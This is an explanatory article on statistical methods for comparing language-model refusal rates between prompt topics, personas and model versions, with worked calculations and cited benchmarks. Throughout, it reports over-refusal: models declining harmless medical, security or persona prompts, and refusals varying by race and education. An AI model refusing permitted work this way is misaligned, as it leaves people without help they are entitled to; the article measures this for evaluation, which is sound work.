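# Statistical tests for comparing refusal and safety-behaviour rates across subgroups and model versions

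## What is being compared when two refusal rates differ?

Developers train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, mainly to keep them from helping with weapons, fraud or abuse. The same training leads them to refuse some harmless requests too. The *refusal rate* is the share of prompts, or of sampled replies, that an evaluator labels as refusals. Evaluators compare this rate between kinds of prompt, such as medical and computer security questions, and between old and new versions of a model. Two such rates nearly always differ a little, even when the model's underlying behaviour is the same. Evaluators use statistical tests to judge how large a gap chance alone could produce.

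### From a reply to a rate

A model's replies are text, and a test needs numbers. A *judge*, which may be a person, a keyword rule or a second language model, gives each reply a 1 if it is a refusal and a 0 if it is anything else. The refusal rate is the mean of these ones and zeros. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) defines its rate in just this way and reports 1.33% for one model and 1.86% for another on the same 913 harmless prompts. In counts, that is a gap of about five replies. (The first figure cannot be exactly right: 12 refusals out of 913 make 1.31%, and 13 make 1.42%. Counts printed beside the percentages would have settled the matter.)

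Refusal rates are hard to compare because some replies are neither a clean answer nor a clean refusal. For *XSTest*, a suite of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted replies by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. One of their partial refusals warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time there. Under the judge's instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), that reply scores 0 because it gives the user something useful. The detector in *Dialectics of Alignment* checks only whether a reply opens with something close to a stock refusal phrase, so it would probably score the same reply 1.

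Studies also differ in how they count garbled, empty and off-topic replies. The instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* give them a 0 unless they clearly refuse. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, labels them "unclear", a third category. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes ambiguous replies in the denominator of the rate but not the numerator. Under that last rule, a version that produces more nonsense than its predecessor but answers the same number of questions will show a lower refusal rate. The definition of refusal can also depend on why a model declines. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, a post from August 2026, counts only replies that decline on safety grounds as refusals, and separates out those that decline because the evidence is missing or unreliable.

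How much can such choices matter? Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models and sorted the replies into five classes. Direct and indirect refusals together made up 30.2% of replies. Adding the non-responsive ones gives 31.5%, and adding partial compliance as well gives 47.3%. (The paper's methods section defines the headline rate in yet another way, as direct refusals plus non-responsive replies, which would come to 30.4%.)

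Changing what counts as a refusal can alter the gap between two refusal rates proportionally more than it alters either rate. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports results for two safety-trained versions of a model, one made by ordinary supervised fine-tuning and one by the paper's own method. On a set of hard but harmless prompts, the first fully refused 39.88% and the second 30.11%, a gap of nearly ten points. The second version also gave many more partial refusals, 9.70% against 0.98%. If those count as refusals too, the rates are 40.86% and 39.81%, and the gap is about one point. A significance test cannot determine which gap is relevant, so the evaluator has to fix the rule before looking at the results and apply it to both versions. A judge's mistakes in applying the rule are a separate problem and affect the tests in their own way.

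### When a higher rate is better

A higher refusal rate is usually better on harmful prompts, where the developer usually wants the model to refuse, but worse on harmless prompts that it should answer. Refusing a harmless prompt is called *over-refusal*, which *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes as declining to give a helpful response even when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Röttger and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that refuses everything, which would be perfectly harmless but useless.

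Models that refuse toxic prompts more often also tend to refuse safe prompts more often. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rates (a value of 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order). If a developer reports only that a new version refuses harmful requests more often, the model may therefore have become better at telling harmful requests from safe ones, or just more cautious about everything. Anthropic reported that, on cyber-related test cases in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate requests more often.

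For the same reason, a higher refusal rate over a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts is neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Weidener and colleagues subtract each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on "dual-use" prompts, which concern dangerous pathogens and toxins. Grok 4.20 ranked first on this difference, at 0.787, but seventh by overall refusal rate. Even this measure is open to dispute, since the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context and one could argue that a model should answer many of them. A test can show that two rates differ, but whether the difference is an improvement depends on which prompts a model should refuse.

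### These prompts, or prompts like them?

Suppose an old version of a model refuses 70 of 400 prompts and a new version refuses 54. If the claim is only about those particular replies to those 400 prompts, there is nothing to test, because we already know that the new version refused 16 fewer.

Some uncertainty arises if the model's replies vary between runs. Most systems choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Röttger and colleagues set it to zero to make the replies deterministic, while Weidener and colleagues set it to 0.7 and collected five replies to each prompt. When replies are random, a claim about the 400 prompts becomes a claim about how often the model *would* refuse them over many runs. The prompts are still fixed, so an evaluator can reduce the uncertainty as far as time and budget allow by collecting more replies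 to each one.

Usually, though, the claim extends beyond the test set. "The new version refuses fewer harmless medical questions" is about such questions in general, and the test set contains only a few hundred of them. A different few hundred would have given different counts, and collecting more replies to the first set can't show how different. The evaluator needs to treat the prompts as a sample only when making this wider claim. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does so by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a "super-population", a hypothetical, infinite set of similar questions.

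*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two targets separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Both terms refer to correct answers, but the same distinction applies to refusals. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the set. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A test result is therefore somewhat ambiguous unless the evaluator states which target it refers to.

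Random sampling of prompts is also an assumption, and it is often doubtful for refusal benchmarks. Röttger and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand, 25 for each type, and deliberately varied the wording. The hard subset of *OR-Bench* consists of about 1,000 safe prompts that several of the largest or newest models had rejected. A refusal rate on that subset may generalise to other prompts that would pass the same filter, but it provides very little evidence about refusals of everyday questions, however small the p-value.

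### The vocabulary of a test

The *null hypothesis* is the claim being tested, here usually that the two true refusal rates are equal. A true rate is the rate over the whole population of prompts. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis holds. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

By convention, an evaluator declares a difference when the p-value falls below 5%. A *Type I error* is declaring a difference where none exists. When the null hypothesis holds, a sound test with a 5% threshold makes this error at most about 5% of the time. A *Type II error* is missing a difference that exists. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists, or one minus the probability of a Type II error.

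The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to sampling. For a refusal rate p from n independently drawn prompts with one reply each, Miller gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For 70 refusals out of 400, p is 0.175 and the standard error is √(0.175 × 0.825 / 400) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. A *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, most often 95%. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 13.8% to 21.2%. An evaluator who saw 17.5% on these 400 prompts should not be surprised by 15% or 20% on another 400 of the same kind. The formula assumes that the 400 results are independent. If half the prompts were paraphrases of the other half, there would be fewer than 400 separate pieces of evidence, and the formula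 would make the estimate look too precise.

### Two designs

*XSTest* contains both of the comparisons that evaluators make most often. One of its prompt types concerns violent-sounding acts in safe settings, such as building a weapon in the game Minecraft. Another concerns public facts that sound private, such as the address of the White House. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts of the first type and 3 of the 25 of the second. Comparing these two rates is an *unpaired comparison* because the subgroups contain different prompts, and no prompt in one has a partner in the other.

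Röttger and colleagues also gave Llama 2 all 250 safe prompts without that system prompt, and full refusals fell from 38% to 14%. This comparison is *paired* because each prompt has one reply with the system prompt and one without it.

Chance variation in the prompts affects paired and unpaired comparisons differently. Suppose an evaluator happens to draw an unusually alarming batch of prompts. In a paired comparison, both versions receive the batch, so both refusal rates rise and much of the difference between them remains. In an unpaired comparison, only one subgroup receives it, so the full effect shows up in the difference. Paired tests use this link between the two sets of replies, and an evaluator who ignores it usually loses information.

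Published results often call for both comparisons. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for that model, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1, and that the refusals were mostly about a few topics, including cybersecurity. These results raise the questions of whether the rate really rose and whether it rose more for some topics than for others.

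### A running example

We can use each method to address such questions with the same invented data set. An evaluator has 400 harmless prompts, 200 on medicine and 200 on computer security. Each prompt goes once to an old version of a model and once to a new one, and a judge labels all 800 replies. Because the prompts are harmless, every refusal is an over-refusal, and lower rates are better.

| All 400 prompts | New version refuses | New version answers | Total |
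|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Old version answers | 14 | 316 | 330 |
| Total | 54 | 346 | 400 |

The rates come from the margins of the table: the old version refused 70 of 400 prompts (17.5%) and the new version refused 54 (13.5%). The cells inside show how often the two versions differed on the same prompt. They behaved alike on 356 prompts. The other 44 are *discordant pairs*, in which only one version refused: the old version in 30 and the new version in 14. If the new version had instead refused 54 of the 70 prompts that the old one refused and no others, the rates would be the same, but there would be only 16 discordant pairs, all refused by the old version alone. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a developer publishes only the two rates.

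The two topics look like this:

| Topic | Both refuse | Only old refuses | Only new refuses | Neither refuses | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (200) | 14 | 16 | 4 | 166 | 15% | 9% |
| Security (200) | 26 | 14 | 10 | 150 | 20% | 18% |

Reading across the rows, the new version refuses less in both topics. The overall fall is four points, which could be due to the particular 400 prompts drawn. Testing this requires a paired comparison because both versions received the same prompts. Comparing the two topics within a column is unpaired, since each topic has its own prompts. The old version refused 20% of the security prompts and 15% of the medical ones. It may be more likely to refuse security prompts in general, or these 200 security prompts may have happened to sound worse than these 200 medical ones.

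The evaluator can also compare the changes across topics. The medical rate fell by six points and the security rate by two, so the gap between the topics grew from five points to nine. Saying that the update helped patients but did little for security engineers involves two claims. The first is that the two changes differ. That difference between differences is noisier than either change alone, and the evaluator may have noticed it only after looking at several other patterns. The second is that the security rate barely changed. The fall from 20% to 18% might be chance, but being unable to tell a change from chance with 200 prompts does not show that the change was zero.

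## How is a difference between two groups of prompts tested?

In the unpaired comparison between topics, the new version refused 18 of the 200 medical prompts (9%) and 36 of the 200 security prompts (18%). Evaluators usually use Student's t-test, Welch's t-test, the two-proportion z-test or Pearson's chi-square test to estimate how often two samples of 200 would differ by nine points or more if the model were equally likely to refuse harmless prompts on either topic. The choice of test matters very little when the groups are equal in size, but it matters more when they are not.

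### The four calculations

Both t-tests compare means, and a refusal rate is the mean of ones and zeros. Student's version assumes that outcomes vary equally in both groups, so it pools the two sample variances into one. With x̄ for a group's mean, s² for its variance and n for its number of prompts, NIST's *T Test* gives the statistic as

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / ( sₚ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ), where sₚ² = [ (n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂² ] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2).

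For data coded as ones and zeros, the sample variance s² equals p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1). This is 0.0823 for the medical prompts and 0.1483 for the security prompts, and the pooled variance is 0.1153. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.1153 × 2/200) = 0.0340, and t = 0.09/0.0340 = 2.65.

The evaluator gets a p-value by comparing t with the t distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Its tails get thinner as the *degrees of freedom* increase, and these increase with the amount of data. Student's test has n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom, here 398, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0084. If the model's true rates were equal in both groups, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one in 120 such studies.

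Welch's t-test drops the assumption of equal variances and gives each group its own:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

The degrees of freedom take more work:

df = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ].

With groups of equal size, the standard error is the same as before, so t is again 2.65. The degrees of freedom fall to 368, but the p-value still rounds to 0.0084.

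The two-proportion z-test starts from the null hypothesis. If the true rates are equal, both samples estimate one common rate, and the best guess at it is all the refusals over all the prompts: p* = 54/400 = 0.135. Penn State's *Comparing Two Population Parameters* divides the gap by the standard error that this common rate implies:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ) = 0.09/0.0342 = 2.63.

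The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.0084. Penn State says to use this approximation only when each group has more than five refusals and more than five answers. The data here meet that condition, since the smallest of the four counts is 18.

Pearson's chi-square test works on counts. At a common rate of 13.5%, we would expect 27 refusals and 173 answers in each group. The statistic adds up, over the four cells, the squared distance between the observed count O and the expected count E, divided by the expected count:

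χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E = 81/27 + 81/27 + 81/173 + 81/173 = 6.94.

With one degree of freedom, the p-value is again 0.0084. In a table with two groups and two outcomes, χ² equals z squared (2.634² = 6.94), so the z-test and the chi-square test are equivalent.

### Why they agree, and where they part

The agreement between t and z has a plain cause. As MacEwan University's statistics textbook points out, a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The rate therefore determines the variance, and all four tests estimate nearly the same standard error. What little separates them is the centre from which they measure the spread. The t-tests measure it around each group's own rate, the z-test around the common 13.5%. For any table with two groups and two outcomes, Student's t follows exactly from chi-square and the total number of prompts N:

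t² = (N − 2)χ² / (N − χ²).

*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* supports this with 10,000 simulated experiments, each with 500 subjects in each of two groups. In the runs with one analysis at the end, the t-test and the chi-square test both detected a large effect 80.98% of the time, and both had a Type I error rate of 5.43%. The chi-square test with *Yates's correction*, which moves each observed count half a unit towards its expected value, detected the effect less often (79.33%) and had a lower Type I error rate (4.68%).

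The situation is different when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose the evaluator still had 400 prompts and the same two rates, 9% and 18%, but had split the prompts unequally between the topics.

| Test | 200 medical, 200 security | 300 medical, 100 security | 100 medical, 300 security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 2.65 (p = 0.0084) | 2.48 (p = 0.014) | 2.15 (p = 0.032) |
| Welch's t | 2.65 (p = 0.0084) | 2.14 (p = 0.034) | 2.48 (p = 0.014) |
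| Two-proportion z | 2.63 (p = 0.0084) | 2.47 (p = 0.014) | 2.14 (p = 0.032) |
| Chi-square | 6.94 (p = 0.0084) | 6.08 (p = 0.014) | 4.58 (p = 0.032) |

Security outcomes vary more than medical ones, because 18% is closer to 50% than 9% is. The security group is also smaller, with only 100 prompts. Welch's test fully accounts for this group's higher variance because it estimates each group's variance separately. The pooled tests use a single variance estimate, which depends mostly on the 300 less variable medical prompts. With 300 security prompts, the order of the tests reverses.

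Penn State's example contains the same split, though the page doesn't comment on it. In the example, 52 of 69 men and 120 of 131 women said they would return a misdelivered $100 bill. The pooled z is −3.15, but the software output printed beneath it shows −2.84, the value with separate variances.

Pooling the variances is defensible for yes-or-no data because two groups with equal true rates also have equal variances. Student's equal-variance assumption therefore holds automatically under the null hypothesis. It can't be relied on for a confidence interval, which has to allow for rates that differ. An evaluator who plans to report an interval may therefore prefer Welch's test, so that the test and the interval can't contradict each other. Whether either t-test is reliable when refusals are very rare is a separate question.

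### Fisher's exact test

All four tests rely on an approximation to a smooth curve. Fisher's exact test counts possibilities directly.

It takes the totals as given: 200 medical prompts, 200 security prompts, 54 refusals. If refusal has nothing to do with topic, the refused prompts are like 54 tickets drawn at random from a box of 400, half of them medical. The number of medical tickets in the draw could be anything from 0 to 54, and each number has a known probability. *PyHLA*, which describes a program for genetic association studies, gives it as the product of the factorials of the four totals, divided by the factorial of N and by the factorials of the four cells. For this design the same quantity is easier to read as

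P(k medical refusals) = C(200, k) × C(200, 54 − k) / C(400, 54),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

An even split of 27 and 27 is the most likely result, with probability 0.116. The observed split, 18 and 36, has probability 0.0036. The two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of every split no more probable than the observed one. These are the splits with 18 or fewer medical refusals and, by symmetry, 36 or more, and their probabilities total 0.012. A chi-square test with Yates's correction gives a similar p-value of 0.013.

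Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.012, while chi-square gives 0.0084. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, attributes the Fisher test's caution to its fixed totals, which allow only a few possible p-values. A split of 20 and 34 gives 0.056, and the next most extreme split, 19 and 35, gives 0.027, with no possible value in between. An evaluator who uses a 5% threshold therefore makes a Type I error only 2.7% of the time with these totals. With chi-square, a split of 20 and 34 is already significant (p = 0.041), so the error rate with the same totals is 5.6%.

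Guides differ slightly on when to use Fisher's test. *Statistics decrypted* recommends it for a two-by-two table when any expected count is below 5. *Operating with Data*, written for heart surgeons, also suggests it for samples under 100 or when any observed count is zero, and adds that it is never wrong for unpaired data. That is true of Type I errors, but using Fisher's test reduces power. The evaluator in our example does not need it, because all the expected counts are at least 27.

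### How large is the gap?

A p-value mixes the size of a gap with the size of the sample, so evaluators should report the gap as well. The simplest measure is the difference, nine percentage points. Its 95% interval uses separate variances:

0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200) = 0.09 ± 0.066.

The interval runs from 2.4 to 15.6 points, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the new version refuses more security prompts than medical ones, but much less confident about how many more.

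The *risk ratio* divides one rate by the other: 18%/9% = 2.0. The *odds ratio* does the same with odds, the number of refusals per answer: (36/164)/(18/182) = 2.22. Intervals for both are calculated on the log scale and converted back. The standard error of the log risk ratio is √(1/36 − 1/200 + 1/18 − 1/200) = 0.27, which gives an interval of 1.2 to 3.4 for the risk ratio. The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/36 + 1/164 + 1/18 + 1/182) = 0.31, which gives an interval of 1.2 to 4.1 for the odds ratio.

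A risk ratio doesn't show how high the rates are. *What’s the Risk* gives the example of 0.2% against 0.1% and 90% against 45%, which both have a risk ratio of 2 although the differences are 0.1 and 45 percentage points. Benign refusals rose from 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5, a ratio of 1.8. The old version in our running example refused 15% of medical prompts and 20% of security prompts, a ratio of only 1.3. The Opus ratio is larger, but the Opus difference is 0.1 percentage points, one fiftieth of the 5-point difference in our example.

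The risk ratio also depends on whether one counts refusals or answers. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* makes the same point about benefits gained and harms avoided in medical trials. The new version refuses security prompts twice as often as medical ones, but it answers medical prompts 1.11 times as often as security prompts (91% against 82%). Both ratios describe the same 400 replies, so a developer could report whichever sounds better. The odds ratio avoids this problem because swapping the outcomes only inverts it, from 2.22 to 1/2.22.

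The weakness of the odds ratio is that readers mistake it for a risk ratio. The two are close when refusals are rare, but the gap grows as refusals become more common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the example of a malaria trial in which 73.8% of one group and 51% of the other took a test, which makes the risk ratio 1.45 and the odds ratio 2.7.

There is no settled convention for whether to compare groups on a relative or an absolute scale. *Absolute vs. relative effects* (Andersen, 2021) examined the last 100 randomised trials with subgroup analyses in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 28 with a yes-or-no primary outcome, 17 compared subgroups on a relative scale and nine on an absolute one. Reporting the four counts lets readers compute whichever measure they prefer.

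### Refusals across 627 personas

Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) published enough counts in *Behavioral Coherence* for readers to check their comparison. They created 627 fictional women, each with an age band, race, education, religion and reproductive history, in proportions taken from a survey of abortion patients. They told six language models to answer a 20-item questionnaire about abortion stigma as each woman, three times with different random seeds. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, refused outright, and it refused 52 to 64 personas (8% to 10%) on each run.

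For the subgroup tests, Sharma and colleagues counted a persona as refused if the model refused it on at least one of the three runs. That raises the overall rate to 17.1% (107 personas), so these percentages aren't comparable with single-reply rates. (The caption to their table counts any failure to give a valid set of answers, which could also take in garbled replies.)

They tested each attribute with chi-square, which also works for more than two groups. The method in NIST's *Do all the processes have the same proportion of defectives?* pools all groups to estimate a common rate, computes expected counts from it, adds up the cells as before, and uses one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. For each attribute, they also report *Cramér's V*, which removes the effect of sample size. With two outcomes, V is √(χ²/N) and ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).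 For the medical and security prompts, it is √(6.94/400) = 0.13. Education had the largest V, at 0.46, followed by race at 0.42, religiosity at 0.37 and age at 0.36, all with p-values below 0.001.

The race result looks different once one splits the statistic by group:

| Race or ethnicity | Personas | Refused at least once | Rate | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 246 | 20 | 8.1% | 13.9 |
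| Black | 187 | 33 | 17.6% | 0.0 |
| Hispanic | 122 | 16 | 13.1% | 1.3 |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 32 | 8 | 25.0% | 1.4 |
| Other | 40 | 30 | 75.0% | 94.9 |
| All | 627 | 107 | 17.1% | 111.6 |

The 40 "Other" personas make up 6% of the sample but contribute 85% of the χ² statistic. Without them, χ² drops to 12.7 (p = 0.005) and V drops from 0.42 to 0.15, so an association remains among the four named groups, but it is much weaker.

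Rates for small groups are also uncertain. The usual 95% interval for the "Other" personas runs from about 62% to 88%, which is wide but still far from the other groups. For the 32 Asian or Pacific Islander personas, it runs from 10% to 40%, and the choice of test matters much more. Comparing these 32 with the 246 White personas, the pooled z-test gives p = 0.003, Fisher's test 0.008 and Welch's test 0.042. The expected number of refusals among the 32 is only 3.2, so the usual rule favours Fisher's test. All three p-values are below 0.05, but quoting only the smallest would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

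The same study shows how measures of size can put gaps in a different order.

| Gap | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" (75.0%) against White (8.1%) | 66.9 points | 9.2 | 33.9 |
| Less than high school (61.2%) against some college (4.2%) | 57.0 points | 14.4 | 35.6 |

The race gap is larger as a difference of rates, and the education gap is larger as a ratio of rates. The odds ratios are almost equal, and reading them as "34 times as likely" would greatly overstate the ratio of the rates.

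### What else differs between the groups?

A small p-value is evidence that two groups of prompts have different refusal rates, but it does not identify the feature that causes the difference. Medical and security prompts differ in topic, and they may also differ in length, vocabulary, and how close they come to an actually dangerous request. When a second feature varies along with the one under study, the comparison can't separate their effects. Statisticians call this *confounding*.

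Confounding could produce the entire gap in our example. Suppose that 100 of the security prompts and 25 of the medical ones contain an alarming word such as "attack" or "overdose", and that the model refuses 30% of prompts with such a word and 6% of those without, regardless of topic. We would then expect 30 + 6 = 36 refusals among the security prompts and 7.5 + 10.5 = 18 among the medical ones, which are the counts the evaluator found. The p-value would still be 0.0084, because the two rates do differ, and a larger sample would only make it smaller. But it would be false to say that the model refuses more security prompts because of their topic, and a developer who believed this would retrain the model on security questions instead of on its response to alarming words.

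This was less of a risk for the personas, since they all came with the same questionnaire. But the prompt template opens with "You are a", then the race label and "woman". If the label was inserted unchanged, 40 prompts began "You are a Other woman", and the model may have reacted to the strange wording as much as to the race.

Age and education also overlap. Sharma and colleagues allowed no persona aged 15 to 18 to hold a degree and at most seven to have some college education. At least 28 of the 35 teenagers therefore have a high-school education or less, and some of the refusal messages mention a minor. Age may account for part of the education gap, but the published counts show that it can't account for most of it. The model refused 70 of the 164 personas with a high-school education or less. Even if those 70 include all 21 of the teenagers it refused, at least 49 refusals remain among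 at most 136 adults, a rate of at least 36%. Among adults with some college education, the rate is at most 14 in 323, or about 4%.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model's safety filters most affected personas that combine several markers of vulnerability (being young, less educated, more religious and non-White). But they tested each attribute separately, so their tests can't show anything about combinations, and some of the refusal rates fit the conclusion poorly. The model refused 34.2% of personas over 40 compared with 14.7% of those aged 25 to 29, and 17.3% of college graduates compared with 4.2% of those with some college.

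An evaluator who suspects a confounder can compare prompts that have the same value of it, for instance medical and security prompts that both lack alarming words. This works only for recorded features, and it leaves fewer prompts in each comparison. Writing the prompts in matched pairs that differ only in topic or persona rules out more alternative explanations at once, and makes the comparison paired.

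## Does the t-test still work when outcomes are yes-or-no or skewed?

Both t-tests work well on refusal labels, although they can fail when refusals are very rare. Student's t-test was designed for measurements that follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, whereas refusal labels are ones and zeros, usually with far more zeros. But the t-tests require a much weaker condition than normality. When the evaluator compared medical with security prompts, both gave the same p-value as the z-test and chi-square test.

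### The mean has to be nearly normal

The t statistic is a mean, or a difference of means, divided by its standard error. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, therefore argues that the normality assumption in practice applies to the mean, however the individual outcomes are distributed. Under the *central limit theorem*, the distribution of the mean gets closer to normal as the sample grows, provided the outcomes are independent and have finite variance. Urbano checked how 25 statistics textbooks explain the paired t-test. Only two applied the assumption to the mean, and five applied it to the raw scores, which would rule out most real data.

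The sample size the t-test needs depends mainly on *skewness*, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetric distribution. For an outcome that equals 1 with probability p, skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), and averaging n outcomes divides it by √n. At a refusal rate of 9%, a single outcome has a skewness of 2.9, but the mean of 200 outcomes has a skewness of only 0.2. At a rate of 1%, the figures are 9.8 and 0.7. A bell curve fits the 1% case badly because the expected number of refusals is only two, and the number can't fall below zero.

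Skewness is less of a problem when comparing two groups than when estimating one rate. If the groups are the same size and have the same true rate, their skewness cancels, and the difference between their observed rates is distributed exactly symmetrically around zero. A test's Type I error rate is defined for equal true rates, so this symmetry applies to it whenever the groups are the same size.

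### Intervals fail sooner than tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT) for small test sets. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

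Most problems occur when rates are near 0% or 100%. The width of the usual interval depends on the observed rate, and it is zero when the observed rate is zero. Suppose the true refusal rate is 1% and the evaluator has 200 prompts. About 13% of such test sets will produce no refusals, giving an interval from 0% to 0%. Mainly for this reason, the interval contains the true rate only about 86.5% of the time.

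Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in other designs. When two models answered separate questions, the usual interval for the difference between them contained the true difference far too rarely in small samples. It also did poorly when both models answered the same questions, and when questions came in related groups, even with a standard error adjusted for the grouping. Only Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumed range of plausible rates, contained the true value as often as they should throughout. These intervals had an advantage in the main simulations because they assumed the same distributions that generated the data. When Bowyer and colleagues generated data from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones, and often did better.

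Bowyer and colleagues say that tests inherit the problem, because a 5% test amounts to checking whether a 95% interval contains zero. But a Type I error can occur only when the true rates are equal. In their paired simulations with equal rates, the usual interval covered the true value about as well as the Bayesian one. The difference in coverage grew as the true rates moved further apart.

Older work on tests supports this. In *The Appropriateness of Some Common Procedures*, D'Agostino, Chase and Belanger (1988) compared tests of two independent rates. They found that even in small samples, the ordinary chi-square test and the two-sample t-test usually had Type I error rates close to or below the stated level. They described Fisher's exact test and Yates's correction as extremely conservative. So an evaluator with a few hundred prompts can usually trust a t-test of whether two rates differ,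 but needs another method to compute an interval for a rate near zero.

### No refusals against five

Rare refusals bring the tests into open disagreement. Suppose a model refuses none of 200 medical prompts and 5 of 200 security prompts. The pooled rate is 5/400 = 1.25%, so

z = 0.025 / √(0.0125 × 0.9875 × 2/200) = 2.25,

which gives a p-value of 0.024. Fisher's test asks how often five refusals scattered at random over the 400 prompts would all land in the same topic. The answer is close to that for five coin tosses all landing the same way, and p is 0.061.

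The table adds a case with very unequal groups.

| Test | 0 of 200 against 5 of 200 | 1 of 40 against 0 of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion z | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Student's t | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Welch's t | 0.025 | 0.32 |
| Fisher's exact | 0.061 | 0.10 |

Fisher's test has even fewer possible p-values here than it had with 54 refusals. Five refusals can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, with p-values of 0.061, 0.37 and 1. None is below 0.05, so with five refusals the test can never give a significant result, whether or not the true rates differ. With six refusals, a 6–0 split is significant (p = 0.030).

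For the groups of 200, the z-test is a better choice than Fisher's exact test if the aim is a 5% error rate. If both true rates are 1.25%, adding up the probabilities of all the tables that are significant under each test gives a Type I error rate of 4.5% for the z-test and both t-tests, and 0.8% for Fisher's. Fisher's test loses power because its error rate is so far below 5%.

That calculation averages over every possible total. Among studies with exactly five refusals, the z-test's error rate would be 6.1%, so people who think the total should be treated as fixed have a reason to prefer Fisher's test. Little (1989), in *Testing the Equality of Two Independent Binomial Proportions*, took up the 1988 article's case again in the same journal. The evaluator should choose the test before seeing the counts, and shouldn't rely heavily on this result, because one refusal among the medical prompts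 would have raised the z-test's p-value from 0.024 to 0.10.

The z-test fails with the unequal groups. The study has only one refusal, and 40 of the 400 prompts are in the small group, so the refusal had a 10% chance of landing there if both groups refuse at the same rate. Fisher's test gives this 10% as its p-value. The z-test gives 0.003, which is far too small, because it uses a normal curve to approximate an outcome with only two possible values. The minimum of about five refusals and five answers per group, which Runestone Academy's *Choice of Procedures for Comparing Two Proportions* also sets for the z-test, is stricter than necessary for two groups of 200, but it excludes cases like this one.

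### Intervals for small counts

The *Wilson interval* repairs the usual interval by changing the standard error. It asks of every candidate true rate whether the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that the candidate itself implies. A candidate of 1% has some spread even if the evaluator saw no refusals, so the interval can't collapse. With p for the observed rate and z = 1.96, the interval is

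[ p + z²/(2n) ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The *Beta-Bernoulli interval* is the Bayesian counterpart. It starts by treating every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the data. After r refusals in n prompts, the plausibility of each rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + n − r, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method but advise against the "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval, which is usually wider than necessary.

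| Refusals | Usual interval | Wilson | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0.01% to 1.8% |
| 5 of 200 | 0.3% to 4.7% | 1.1% to 5.7% | 1.1% to 5.7% |
| 18 of 200 | 5.0% to 13.0% | 5.8% to 13.8% | 5.8% to 13.8% |

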